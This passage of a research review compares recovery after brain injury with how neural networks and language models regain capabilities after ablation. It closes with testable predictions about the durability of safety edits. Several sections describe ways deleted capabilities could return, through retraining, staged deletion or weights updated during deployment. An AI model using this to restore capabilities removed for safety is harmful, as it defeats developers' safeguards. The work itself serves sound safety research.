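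The hardest case for Makin and Krakauer is an experiment on newborn ferrets. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the auditory pathway, and the auditory cortex developed an orderly map of the orientations of visual lines. As adults, the ferrets could detect light through this pathway, and they lost most of this ability when researchers destroyed the rewired cortex. Makin and Krakauer reply that detecting light doesn't require the orientation map, and that the auditory and visual cortex may process their inputs in similar ways. This is reasonable, but the auditory cortex still received visual input and developed responses that it normally lacks. Their conclusion that reorganisation "does not exist" seems too strong for animals rewired at birth, though it fits the evidence from injured adults well.

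Part of the disagreement is about what counts as remapping. If tissue that contributed almost nothing before an injury supports the function afterwards, many researchers would call that remapping even if weak connections were there all along. For forecasting, it matters more whether the replacement could have been found before the injury. If recovery mostly strengthens what already exists, measurements of the intact brain should contain information about the replacement. The mouse results suggest that a single measurement may not be enough, because neurons that can respond to sound are often silent on a given day.

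### The proportional recovery rule

One well-known forecast of recovery uses neither the size nor the location of the lesion. Prabhakaran, Krakauer and colleagues (2008) studied arm movement after stroke, using the Fugl-Meyer scale, on which a normal arm scores 66. They found that most patients regained about 70% of what they had lost:

improvement ≈ 0.7 × (66 − initial score)

Under the rule, a patient who starts at 26 has lost 40 points and should regain 28, finishing at 54. Some patients with severe initial impairment recover far less than the rule predicts. Excluding them makes the rule look more accurate, but to use it this way, a doctor needs to identify those patients at the start.

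In *Recovery after stroke* (2019), Hope and colleagues raised a more basic objection. Improvement is the final score minus the initial score, and the loss is 66 minus the initial score. The initial score therefore enters both quantities, which can make them correlate strongly even when it says nothing about the outcome. Four invented patients show the problem:

| Initial score | Final score | Loss | Improvement |
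|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 56 | 45 |
| 20 | 45 | 46 | 25 |
| 30 | 45 | 36 | 15 |
| 40 | 55 | 26 | 15 |

The correlation between initial and final scores is exactly zero, so a patient's initial score doesn't help predict their final score. Yet the correlation between loss and improvement is 0.91, which means that loss "explains" 83% of the variation in improvement.

The scale's upper limit of 66 adds to the problem. Many patients with mild strokes finish close to 66, even if they still have difficulties. If every patient finished at exactly 66, each patient's improvement would equal their initial loss, and the correlation between the two would be 1.

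This doesn't prove the rule wrong. In the table, the line that best fits improvement against loss has a slope of 1, not 0.7, so the artefact can explain a high correlation without explaining the particular fraction. Rearranging the rule gives

final score ≈ 46.2 + 0.3 × initial score

Researchers can test this version on new patients without putting the initial score on both sides. But its forecast is much less impressive, because it predicts a final score between 46 and 66 for every patient, and severely impaired patients often finish well below that range.

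### Whether self-repair scores have the same problem

The formula for self-repair includes the ablated component's direct effect, so anyone who plots self-repair against the direct effect has the same quantity on both axes. Four invented heads, whose direct effect falls to zero when they are ablated, give the same pattern as the patients:

| Direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
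| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The direct effect has a correlation of 0.91 with self-repair even though it is unrelated to the change in the logit. Each self-repair value can still be correct, just as each patient's improvement is real, but the correlation is not evidence that direct effects predict what an ablation will do to the output. Errors in measuring the direct effect would make the correlation even more misleading, because the same errors would enter the self-repair values.

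This problem affects the Hydra-effect measurements less, because McGrath and colleagues did not obtain the response by subtraction. Even so, a measure that predicts the response well can predict the damage less well. Suppose that later layers restore 70% of a loss on average and that the size of the loss explains 92% of the variation in their response. If the damage at the output is the loss minus the response, the size of the loss explains only about 68% of the variation in the damage. The unexplained variation is the same size in both cases, but the explained variation is smaller for the damage because the later layers have cancelled most of the loss.

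Relearning scores need the same check. When Chen and colleagues edited a 1-billion-parameter model, lower scores after the edit went with larger rises during relearning for the four methods other than weight pruning. Some of this pattern is automatic, because the rise is the final score minus the score after the edit. But that can't be the main explanation, because the scores after the edit differed by at most 0.075 while the rises differed by 0.5, and the final scores were in the same order as the rises.

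It is safer to plot the change in the logit, or the final score after retraining, directly against the predictor. If the direct effect is noisy because it depends on the choice of replacement text, researchers can estimate it with one set of replacements and measure self-repair with another, so that the two measurements don't share errors.

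## Timing of recovery in the brain: diaschisis, critical periods and retraining

Deficits after a brain injury are usually worst at the start, and some fade within days or weeks without any training. Anyone who forecasts recovery from an early examination therefore has to judge how much of the deficit comes from destroyed tissue and how much from undamaged tissue that has temporarily stopped working.

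### Diaschisis

The neurologist Constantin von Monakow wrote about such failures of undamaged tissue in 1897 and was calling them diaschisis by 1902. He revised the idea until 1914, according to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*. He thought function returns after less severe injuries once the diaschisis wears off. He regarded this recovery as passive, so it should not depend on practice.

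An injury can stop undamaged neurons from firing by cutting off some of their input. Suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches 10, and it normally receives 7 from its neighbours and 5 from a distant region. If an injury destroys the distant region, the neuron receives only 7 and stops firing. If its threshold then gradually falls to 6, the input from its neighbours is enough to make it fire again.

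Brain scans show diaschisis as reduced blood flow or metabolism in a region far from the injury. In the best-studied form, a stroke on one side of the brain reduces activity in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which has a separate blood supply but strong connections to the damaged side. Jia, Sheng and Naeije (2025), in *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke*, combined 66 studies of 3,021 patients and found diaschisis in 53% of the patients. The figure ranged from 28% with one kind of MRI to 67% with another.

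The evidence that diaschisis is temporary is weaker than the usual definition suggests. In studies using SPECT, a scan that tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer, 50% of patients scanned in the first week had diaschisis, as did 58% of those scanned later. These were different patients, so the figures don't show how diaschisis changes in any one person. Only six studies scanned the same patients repeatedly, at intervals from three days to five years, and Jia and colleagues conclude that diaschisis may persist in some patients. An early scan can therefore show that an intact region is underactive, but not whether it will recover.

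### Silencing and permanent lesions

If von Monakow was right, suddenly shutting down a brain region should disturb some skills that don't depend on it, and these skills should return without practice. This is hard to test with basic movements, because an injured animal practises them whenever it moves, so Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, used learned skills that animals don't practise incidentally.

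Otchy and colleagues worked with rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Earlier work had found that rats could still do this five to ten days after losing the relevant part of the motor cortex. But when Otchy and colleagues injected the motor cortex of five trained rats with a drug that silences neurons, performance collapsed. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days later it pressed the lever as well as it had before the lesion.

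Experiments on zebra finches gave a similar result. A brain region called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which controls the timing of song. Silencing Nif made adult birds produce something like the babble of young ones. Birds that permanently lost Nif did not sing on the first day, but their songs were close to normal when they resumed on the second. They had not practised in between, so they can't have relearned the song.

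To follow the recovery, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, activity in HVC dropped immediately and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. Within two to three days, both the songs and the pattern of HVC activity during singing returned to normal. HVC activity changed more when the lesion destroyed more of Nif, so general side effects of the procedure are unlikely to explain the change.

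Otchy and colleagues also simulated HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each triggering the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, so activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped before the end. The simulated song recovered when each neuron's threshold fell until it fired at its usual rate. The birds' songs slowed down and broke off early after the lesion, as the simulation predicted, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't exclude other mechanisms.

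These results weaken the common inference that if silencing a region disrupts a behaviour, the region is instructive, meaning that it provides information or computation the behaviour needs. The region may instead be permissive, meaning that other regions need its activity to work normally. Temporary silencing can't distinguish the two, because it ends before the other regions have had time to adjust.

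Recovery after a permanent lesion is also ambiguous. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that the lost region may have been permissive, or another region may have taken over its work. *Methods matter* gives an example from monkeys, which have two structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either structure impairs these movements only briefly, but destroying both causes a lasting impairment. As with the OR gate described earlier, single lesions would not reveal that the animal needs at least one of the two.

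Ablations in language models are similarly ambiguous because they can also disrupt downstream components. If adjusting a few constants restores a capability after a safety edit, as adjusted thresholds may have restored the finches' song, the deleted weights were probably permissive.

### Slow and sudden damage

Surgeons can sometimes remove a large area of brain along with a low-grade glioma, a slow-growing tumour, without causing a detectable deficit. A stroke that destroys less tissue in the same area may leave a patient unable to speak. One explanation is that a slow-growing tumour gives the rest of the brain time to take over.

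Another is that the two conditions damage tissue differently, since a glioma can contain neurons that still work. Experimenters can avoid this problem by removing the same tissue all at once in some animals and in stages in others. *Modeling spatio-temporal dynamics of network damage and network recovery* (Saeedghalati and Abbassian, 2015) cites experiments on rats, cats and monkeys in which the time between operations strongly affected the deficits.

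*Solving the paradox of the equipotential and modular brain* (Keidel, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph, 2010) reproduced the contrast between strokes and gliomas in an artificial network. *Presurgical Executive Functioning in Low-Grade Glioma Patients Cannot Be Topographically Mapped* describes the model as having two sub-networks, each of which mainly performs one function and contributes slightly to the other. Sudden damage to the first sub-network severely impaired its function but left the other function almost intact. When the researchers instead destroyed the first sub-network gradually while training continued, its function declined only slightly because the second sub-network took it over.

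Keidel and colleagues attribute the poor recovery after sudden damage to the surviving units, which are already trained for another function and have little capacity to learn a new one. During gradual damage, the failing sub-network presumably still performs part of the task, so the other sub-network can take over in small steps.

Saeedghalati and Abbassian's simulations show how much the outcome depends on assumptions about learning. One of their networks has three layers of 500 units and learns to produce a particular output pattern from an input pattern. They removed neighbouring units from the middle layer, either all at once or one at a time while learning continued, and counted the wrong output units. When the learning rate was constant, removing 80 units gradually produced a lower peak of errors than removing them all at once, but the network then recovered at a similar pace in both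 cases.

A permanent difference appeared only when they made the learning rate fall as errors increased:

learning rate = η₀ × √(1 − ((*H* − 5) / (*H*ᶜ − 5))²)

This applies when *H* is between 5 and a critical value *H*ᶜ. Below 5 errors the network learns at the full rate η₀, and above *H*ᶜ it hardly learns. With *H*ᶜ set to 35, a network with 20 errors still learns at 87% of the full rate, and one with 34 errors learns at 26%. Removing 30 units at once pushed the network past 35 errors and it never recovered, but removing them gradually kept it below that limit and it recovered. The permanent failure therefore follows from the assumption that severe damage stops learning, which the researchers chose as a worst case.

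If gradual damage has the same effect in language models, deleting components in several rounds, with training in between, may give the rest of the network time to take over the capability. The risk would be greatest if the training data exercised that capability.

Slow damage can still impair cognition. *Presurgical Executive Functioning* tested memory, attention and mental flexibility in 156 patients with low-grade gliomas before surgery. On the test that one group found hardest, repeating digits backwards, 20% of patients were impaired, compared with an expected 6.7% of healthy people. The tumour's location did not reliably predict who was impaired. The paper suggests that slow damage spreads small losses over the regions that compensate. With so few impaired patients, however, the study could also have missed a real effect of location.

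### Critical periods in development

In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel kept one eye closed in young kittens for weeks or months. The kittens could see very little with that eye after it was reopened, because most of the visual cortex no longer responded to it. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long had little effect. An untreated cataract or squint can similarly leave a child with poor vision in an otherwise healthy eye. Language seems to have a critical period too. Deaf people who first encounter a sign language late in childhood typically don't become as fluent as those who learn it from birth.

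Young brains are also more adaptable, which suggests that earlier damage is less harmful. In the 1930s, Margaret Kennard found that monkeys that lost motor cortex in infancy moved better than monkeys that lost it as adults. Children who lose the use of the left hemisphere early in life can often develop language in the right one, but adults rarely do so to the same degree.

The rule that younger brains recover better from injury, often called the Kennard principle, has many exceptions. Kennard herself saw some deficits emerge only as the monkeys grew up. Bryan Kolb and coworkers found that rats did worse after losing frontal cortex in their first few days of life than after losing it as adults, while rats injured at around ten days old did better than either group. In a simulation of developing cortex, earlier lesions did more harm, sometimes after a period without symptoms, and the mature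 network was fairly robust.

A young brain can reorganise more easily than an adult one, but it also has more left to develop and may need the lost tissue to do so. Age alone is therefore a poor predictor, because the outcome also depends on which abilities the brain has already established and which still need the damaged region.

### When to train after a stroke

In adults, a stroke seems to trigger a period of heightened plasticity. For several weeks, neurons near the injury switch on genes involved in growth and form new connections. Training should therefore help more during this period than after it.

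In *Efficacy of Rehabilitative Experience Declines with Time after Focal Ischemic Brain Injury*, Biernaskie, Chernenko and Corbett (2004) gave rats five weeks of reaching practice in a stimulating environment, starting 5, 14 or 30 days after a stroke. The rats that started on day 5 regained the most skill, and those that started on day 14 improved less. Those that started on day 30 did no better than rats kept in ordinary housing without the training.

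A clinical trial found a similar but less certain pattern. In *Critical Period After Stroke Study (CPASS)*, Dromerick, Geed and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 72 patients to usual care alone or to 20 extra hours of arm training at one of three times. They measured arm function a year after the stroke on a scale with a maximum of 57 points:

| Start of extra training | Advantage over usual care |
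|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 5.3 points |
| After 2–3 months | 6.9 points |
| After at least 6 months | 2.4 points (not statistically significant) |

Training in the first few months seems to have helped, but the groups were too small to show that it was better than training after six months. The trial also isn't evidence for starting as early as possible. In a much larger trial, AVERT (2015), patients who got out of bed sooner and more often, starting within 24 hours of a stroke, were slightly less likely to have a good outcome three months later (46% versus 50%).

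Recovered function can decline again. Meyer, Verheyden and colleagues (2015) followed stroke patients from four European rehabilitation centres and found that, five years after the stroke, their movement and everyday abilities had fallen back to about where they were at two months. Lack of practice may have contributed, but so may ageing and further illness.

Edward Taub's experiments with monkeys give more direct evidence that disuse matters. Monkeys that had lost feeling in one arm stopped using it, but many began to use it again when Taub restrained the other arm. In *Stroke Rehabilitation Reaches a Threshold*, Han, Arbib and Schweighofer (2008) simulated a patient who chooses whichever arm has worked better. If therapy brought the weak arm above a certain level, the patient kept using it and it kept improving. Otherwise, the patient stopped using it and relied on the other arm. Two patients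 with nearly equal ability at the end of therapy could therefore have very different outcomes.

### Critical learning periods in image classifiers

Critical periods in animals depend partly on chemical changes that make the brain less plastic with age. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, asked whether artificial networks, which have no such chemistry, could have similar periods. They trained networks to classify small photographs, first using images blurred as if by a cataract, and then using sharp images for 160 epochs (passes through the data).

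If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the networks never caught up with those trained only on sharp images, and their final error was up to three times as high. In another test, blurring the images for just 40 epochs did the most lasting harm when it began around epoch 30 and very little when it began much later.

Not every disturbance had this effect. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs recovered fully. Networks first trained on random noise did better than those first trained on blurred images, perhaps because networks learn nothing from noise, whereas blurred images train them to ignore fine detail. Similarly, raising animals in darkness can prolong the critical period and do less harm than distorting their vision.

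Achille and colleagues linked the timing to Fisher information, which measures how much a network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights:

total Fisher information = average of ‖∇ log *p*(*y*|*x*)‖²

Here *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the network assigns to label *y* for image *x*, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The average is taken over the training images, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The total rose steeply early in training and then fell, even though accuracy was still improving slowly. The harm done by a temporary blur rose and fell in much the same way.

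They interpret the fall as a loss of the ability to reorganise. Training on blurred images concentrated the information in the last layer. Removing the blur early shifted the information towards the middle layers, as in a normal network, but removing it late hardly changed the distribution.

The connection is a correlation, though, and Fisher information can also fall because the network's predictions become more confident, whether or not it has become worse at learning. For example, in a network with one weight, an input of 1 and two possible labels, the formula reduces to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of one label. This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99.

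The lasting deficit also depended on the training settings. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the main experiment with a learning rate that fell by 3% per epoch. A network trained on blurred images for 60 epochs therefore starts training on sharp images at only 16% of the original learning rate. Resetting the rate to its original value at that point removed most of the deficit, and larger resets worked better than smaller ones.

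Achille and colleagues also found a critical period when the learning rate was constant, so the falling rate can't be the whole explanation. But their conclusion that no amount of further training could overcome the deficit now looks too strong. This is another reason to tune the learning rate before comparing how well edited models recover.

Overall accuracy can also hide a remaining deficit. When Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes early in training, the networks later mistook other images for members of those classes, even when their accuracy remained high.

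### Tests in language and speech models

People who start learning a second language late usually find it harder but keep their first language. By contrast, *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) found that training on one language helped language models learn another, and that they forgot the first when training on it stopped. The models showed the human pattern only when their weights were made harder to change partway through training. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) found no clear critical-period effects in speech models either.

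Early training can leave traces after a capability is lost. The adoptee models in *Lost but not erased* relearned a lost language faster than other models learned it. After the switch from German to French, their accuracy on German fell to 25.9% within 4,000 training updates. Scrambling the audio information gave almost the same score, 25.4%, so the German part of the model was no longer getting anything useful from the sound. But the first four of the model's 12 audio-processing layers still responded to German speech somewhat as a German-only model did. Their similarity to that model fell and then levelled off, while the later layers had almost no similarity to it.

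The traces contributed to the relearning advantage. Replacing the earliest layers with those of a model that had never learned the lost language removed a significant part of it. However, a model that had switched from English to French showed a trace of 6.3% on German speech, compared with 8.3% for the one that had switched from German. Much of what persisted was therefore probably common to English and German.

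*Lost but not erased* attributes these traces to entrenchment. Later layers build on what earlier ones compute, so changing an early layer risks disrupting the layers after it. This would also explain why blurring images, which affects fine visual detail, did more lasting harm to image classifiers than turning them upside down. It also suggests that a safety edit that deletes only late components could stop a model from displaying a capability but leave early features that speed up relearning.

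More training doesn't always leave a stronger trace or make a model easier to adapt. For three of the four language pairs tested, the trace was largest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and then declined slightly. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that very long pretraining can worsen a model's performance after fine-tuning, partly because further changes to its weights do more damage to what it has learned.

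The timing of weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small, can matter too. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) found that whether transformers learned to combine rules or merely memorised examples depended on when weight decay was active, and that this window was sharper than in image classifiers. But it found no such window for grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after memorising its training data.

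These experiments changed the training data or settings at different times. The closest counterpart to studying brain injuries at different ages would be to delete the same components at several points in training and compare how well the networks recover.

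## Where the comparison with brains fails

Researchers can save copies of a network at several points in training and delete the same components from each copy, which they can't do with a brain. This and several other differences affect which findings about brain injury can help predict whether a network will recover.

### Exact and repeatable damage

A stroke happens once, in one brain, and doctors seldom have detailed test results from before it. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, note that a stroke often damages neighbouring regions that share a blood supply, which makes it hard to tell which region's damage caused a deficit. In a network, an experimenter can remove one component, put it back, remove another, and compare each result with the intact network on the same prompts. *Connectomes*, a paper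 on maps of the brain's wiring, describes large-scale editing of single synapses in living brains as still only an aspiration.

Much of the uncertainty about location in patients doesn't apply to networks, because an experimenter can test each suspect component separately. However, *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* points out that adding or removing activity may force a brain into a state that would not occur naturally, and zero ablation can do the same to a network. Repeating an ablation on identical copies of a network provides little evidence about other models, because every copy comes from the same training run.

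### Frozen weights

Some deficits after a stroke fade without practice as diaschisis wears off. A deployed language model with frozen weights has no such process. Apart from any random sampling of words, it will answer the same prompts the same way in a year, so the results of a test run right after an edit stay valid. Forecasts that rely on elapsed time therefore fail for such a model. Forecasts of immediate compensation still apply, because it requires no change in the weights, and so do forecasts of relearning if they count training steps instead of weeks.

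The exception is a model that keeps learning while people use it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on updating weights during deployment and describes this work as growing fast. For example, *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates the last weight matrix of a model's MLP blocks during use. If a safety edit had set some of those weights to zero, the updates could change them again unless the developer blocked this. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a method that derives its training signal from the model's own answers to unlabelled questions. A model trained this way could perhaps strengthen a weak remnant of a capability without anyone supplying the right answers.

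A durability test on the original weights would not cover the updated ones. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) raises this problem for safety reviews in general, because test reports and outside approvals refer to one fixed set of weights.

### What can change during recovery

Backpropagation can change every trainable weight, so the first layer can adjust to an ablation in the last. Brain tissue can reorganize far less freely, because new connections have to grow from surviving neurons, dead neurons are rarely replaced, and the surviving tissue needs a blood supply.

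Some damaged tissue also stays alive but works poorly. To imitate this, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* overwrote some components with random weights and silenced others. With both methods, damaging components linked to a type of aphasia caused a more aphasia-like decline than damaging the same number of randomly chosen components. The location of damage therefore matters in networks too, but physical distance from it probably doesn't. When DistilBERT relearned place names, for instance, the concept moved to earlier layers instead of settling next to the deleted neurons.

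There is better support for predicting that recovery will build on parts that could already nearly do the job. The "primed" neurons in DistilBERT are tentative evidence for this in networks, and in the dispute over remapping, Makin and Krakauer argue that it is true of brains.

Brains and networks also differ in how much of their practice can be controlled. A therapist can add hours of training to a patient's ordinary life but can't control the rest of it, whereas a developer, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can choose every example in the retraining data. Recovery depends on practice in both cases, but developers can't use typical recovery times from the clinic to predict how a network will recover. When Wang and colleagues retrained a damaged mixture-of-experts model, its grammar either recovered partly or rose above its original level, depending on the data they used.

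### One-way computation

Brain regions often connect in both directions, so an injury can silence regions that send signals to the damaged one as well as regions that receive signals from it. In a single pass through a transformer, an ablation affects only the components that come after it. Earlier components and other heads in the same layer can't break or compensate, so a search for backups can exclude them.

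This restriction weakens when a model writes a long answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so even the earliest layers soon process text that the damage has altered. Experiments that score only one next token can't detect this.

### Comparing damaged models with stroke patients

Fridriksson and colleagues propose using stroke lesions as an external reference for interpreting language models. They first trained linear models to predict how much of each of 24 brain regions a stroke had destroyed, using the mistakes patients made in picture naming (214 patients) and sentence completion (184 patients). Even in the best-predicted region, the mistakes explained only 26% of the variation in damage.

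They then added random noise to one layer at a time in a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters, gave it the same tests, and converted its mistakes into a predicted brain lesion. For each noise setting, they found the five patients whose mistakes were most similar to the model's and correlated their average lesion with the predicted one. The correlation was higher than for randomly chosen patients in 67.1% of 1,987 settings for naming and 68.3% of 2,228 for sentence completion. The average gains in correlation were small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

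This test is less demanding than it looks because the predicted lesion depends only on the mix of mistakes, and the linear models had already learned which lesions go with which mistakes in these patients. Any source of roughly humanlike mistakes, even a random number generator, would probably beat random patients. A baseline of invented error profiles could show whether the language model adds anything. Fridriksson and colleagues claim only that the behaviour is similar, and they acknowledge that the apparent anatomical split between errors of meaning and errors of sound may come from the patient data.

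*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used the same model to imitate individual patients. Running 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level with 50 random seeds each produced 200,000 damaged versions. For 97.8% of 278 patients, at least one version matched the patient in six or more of seven response categories, within the variation expected on a retest.

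A close match isn't surprising with so many versions to choose from. When Yang and colleagues drew only five combinations at random, they found a match for 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% for artificial profiles whose categories they drew separately. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because the seven counts in a real profile must add up to 175 and separately drawn counts need not.

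The two papers also differ on how vulnerable the early layers are. Fridriksson and colleagues report that the earliest layers were fairly robust, but Yang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 20.2% after damaging the first layer and 71.9% after damaging the last. Different noise levels may explain the discrepancy. If so, findings about which layers of a model are vulnerable apply only to the kind and strength of damage tested.

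Roll and colleagues asked whether symptoms generally combine in damaged models as they do in patients. Speech-language experts labelled 306 human texts and 255 model texts. Of these, 50 human texts and no model texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome. In a larger comparison, difficulty finding words appeared in 22.2% of human texts and 0.3% of model texts, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of human texts and 43.4% of model texts. So damaged models as a group do not resemble patients, even though a search can find some that resemble particular patients.

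Part of the mismatch probably arises because people assemble words from sounds, while language models choose tokens. Some patients in the study by Yang and colleagues mostly made sound-alike errors, such as "pair" for "pear", and made them on about 38% of the pictures. The model's rate never exceeded 8.4%, even with damage to its most susceptible layer.

The same symptom can also have different causes. A patient who gives no answer may be trying and failing to retrieve the word, while a model that gives none may have lost the ability to produce any usable text. Similar errors are therefore poor evidence of similar damage, and even weaker evidence of how either system will recover.

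### Broken text that counts as recovery

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for aphasia-like lesions in 11 models, including chat models from the Llama-2 and Qwen3.5 families. The models retold Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Their answers were scored by a classifier trained on transcripts from people with and without aphasia and on 259 samples of broken model output.

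The search ablated each attention head alone and ranked the heads by how strongly the classifier then assigned the answer to a target type of aphasia. It combined the top heads until the classifier's probability for that type passed 0.5, then restored the heads that weren't needed. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. One lesion in Llama-2-13B-chat ablated 101 of the model's 1,600 heads. The success rate is less impressive because the same classifier guided the search and defined success, although experts agreed with its labels on 90% of the damaged models' answers.

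Some lesions targeted Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech) and others Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with little meaning). The lesions also impaired the model's answers to new prompts, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. This does not show that the ablated heads are the model's counterpart to a language area in the brain.

The researchers then tried to reverse the lesions. They calculated the direction in the residual stream that separates patients' transcripts from those of other speakers, and removed it from the damaged model. They counted a lesion as "undone" if the model's answer was no longer of the targeted type. By that definition, removing the direction undid 53 of the 54 lesions, but the classifier labelled 52 of those 53 answers as broken text, and none matched the intact model's answer. Removing a random direction undid 50 or 51 lesions.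 The figure of 53 alone would suggest almost complete recovery, when most of the answers had changed from one kind of failure to another.

The labels can also be wrong. In a related experiment, the researchers pushed intact models towards aphasia-like speech, and at least one of two experts judged 52 of the answers to be broken text. The classifier labelled 30 of these as Broca's aphasia. It also labelled the intact model's answer as broken for 13 of the 54 lesions, although all of these answers passed a separate fluency check. A recovery test therefore needs to measure whether the model can do what the intact model did, because the disappearance of a symptom doesn't show that it can.

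### Testing lesion inference on a small network

Inferring function from lesions can also fail in both brains and networks. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, describe an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. Some lesions stopped only particular games from starting, but the transistors performed simple operations that were not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording called the results "grossly misleading".

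Fakhar and Hilgetag ran a similar test on a network with 19 neurons and 51 connections, which they had evolved to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections did no harm, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection.

When neuron 0 is the most active output, the player does nothing. One input excites this neuron, and its connection to itself holds it down. Without that connection, neuron 0 dominates and the player freezes. Cutting the input as well restores the play, although no other weight has changed. Neuroscientists call such a reversal the Sprague effect, after a similar finding in cats. In simplified form, with 1 for normal play and 0 for a frozen player:

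| Self-connection | Exciting input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Cut | Intact | 0 |
| Intact | Cut | 1 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 |

Single cuts suggest that the input is irrelevant. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead calculated Shapley values, a measure from game theory that averages the change in score from restoring an element over every possible order of restoration. With two connections, there are two orders. Restoring the self-connection first leaves the score at 1, and restoring it second raises the score from 0 to 1, so its value is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Restoring the input first lowers the score from 1 to 0, and restoring it second changes nothing, so its value is (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. The full analysis also gave the self-connection a positive value and the input a negative one.

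The number of possible lesions doubles with every added component. Even 19 neurons allow 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method to any trained network. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) found in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* that a unit's activity can differ from its causal contribution, so recording which units are active isn't a safe substitute for lesioning them.

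We can't tell from one small evolved network how common such reversals are in language models. In GPT-2 small, deleting the known backup heads as well adds to the damage instead of reducing it.

### What the analogy still supports

The mismatch with aphasia is only weak evidence against using brain research to forecast recovery. Whether a patient confuses similar sounds depends on how brains assemble speech, but any system can keep an ability after losing one route if it has another. This applies to attention heads as well as to the two structures that trigger eye movements in monkeys. Redundancy, distributed processing and learning after damage can produce similar patterns of loss and recovery in brains and networks without any shared biology.

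Roll and colleagues cite a small artificial network, described by Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice in 1991, in which damage produced errors like those of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder. In later work by David Plaut and Shallice, one kind of damage impaired one ability more than another, and a different kind did the reverse. The network had no separate modules, although neuropsychologists often take this pattern as evidence of them. *Lost in translation* also uses artificial networks to illustrate that looking for a single necessary part is misleading when many factors jointly cause an outcome.

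This defence also limits the analogy. If the analogy rests on abstract causes, researchers have to check whether, and how strongly, those causes are present in the network whose recovery they want to predict. On the name task, the larger Pythia models compensated much less than the smaller ones, although all of them share the same general features with brains.

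## Predictions for safety edits and how to test them

Findings about brain lesions help with safety edits only if they lead to predictions an experiment could contradict. The table lists seven such predictions. "Published" means researchers have seen the effect in some network, usually a small one. "Inference" means the prediction extends results about brains, compression or frozen networks to a case that nobody seems to have tested directly.

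| | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At equal size, deleting a whole redundant set lasts longer than deleting part of it | Inference |
| 2 | Deleting in stages, with training in between, leaves more recovery than deleting at once | Inference |
| 3 | Brief unrelated training restores some of the early loss, and more of it after zero ablation than after mean ablation | First half published, second half inference |
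| 4 | The capability returns in units that already responded to related content | Published, but tentative |
| 5 | Recovery time depends on when the network learned the capability and how much training followed | Published for forgetting, inference for deletion |
| 6 | With frozen weights, recovery does not grow with time | Inference from how networks compute |
| 7 | Training that rewards the capability restores it faster than training on a competing task | Published |

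### 1. Whole and partial deletion

Monkeys that lose one of the two structures that trigger rapid eye movements soon recover, but losing both causes a lasting impairment. A network may behave similarly if several heads can each support a capability. Training would only have to strengthen the surviving heads, but if all of them were ablated, it would have to build a replacement.

To test this, an experimenter first finds the redundant set, for example with conditional co-ablation. Suppose it contains 12 heads. The experimenter ablates all 12 in one copy of the network, and six of them plus six unrelated heads in another, so both copies lose the same number of weights. Both then train on the same data. The first copy will probably start from a lower score, which would lengthen its recovery even if it relearned at the same rate. The experimenter can correct for this by counting training tokens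 only from a score that both copies pass as they recover. The prediction fails if, by this count, the second copy needs at least as many tokens to recover as the first.

Gong and colleagues found extra damage when they ablated the name-movers and their backups together. This is the best evidence so far, but it doesn't cover retraining.

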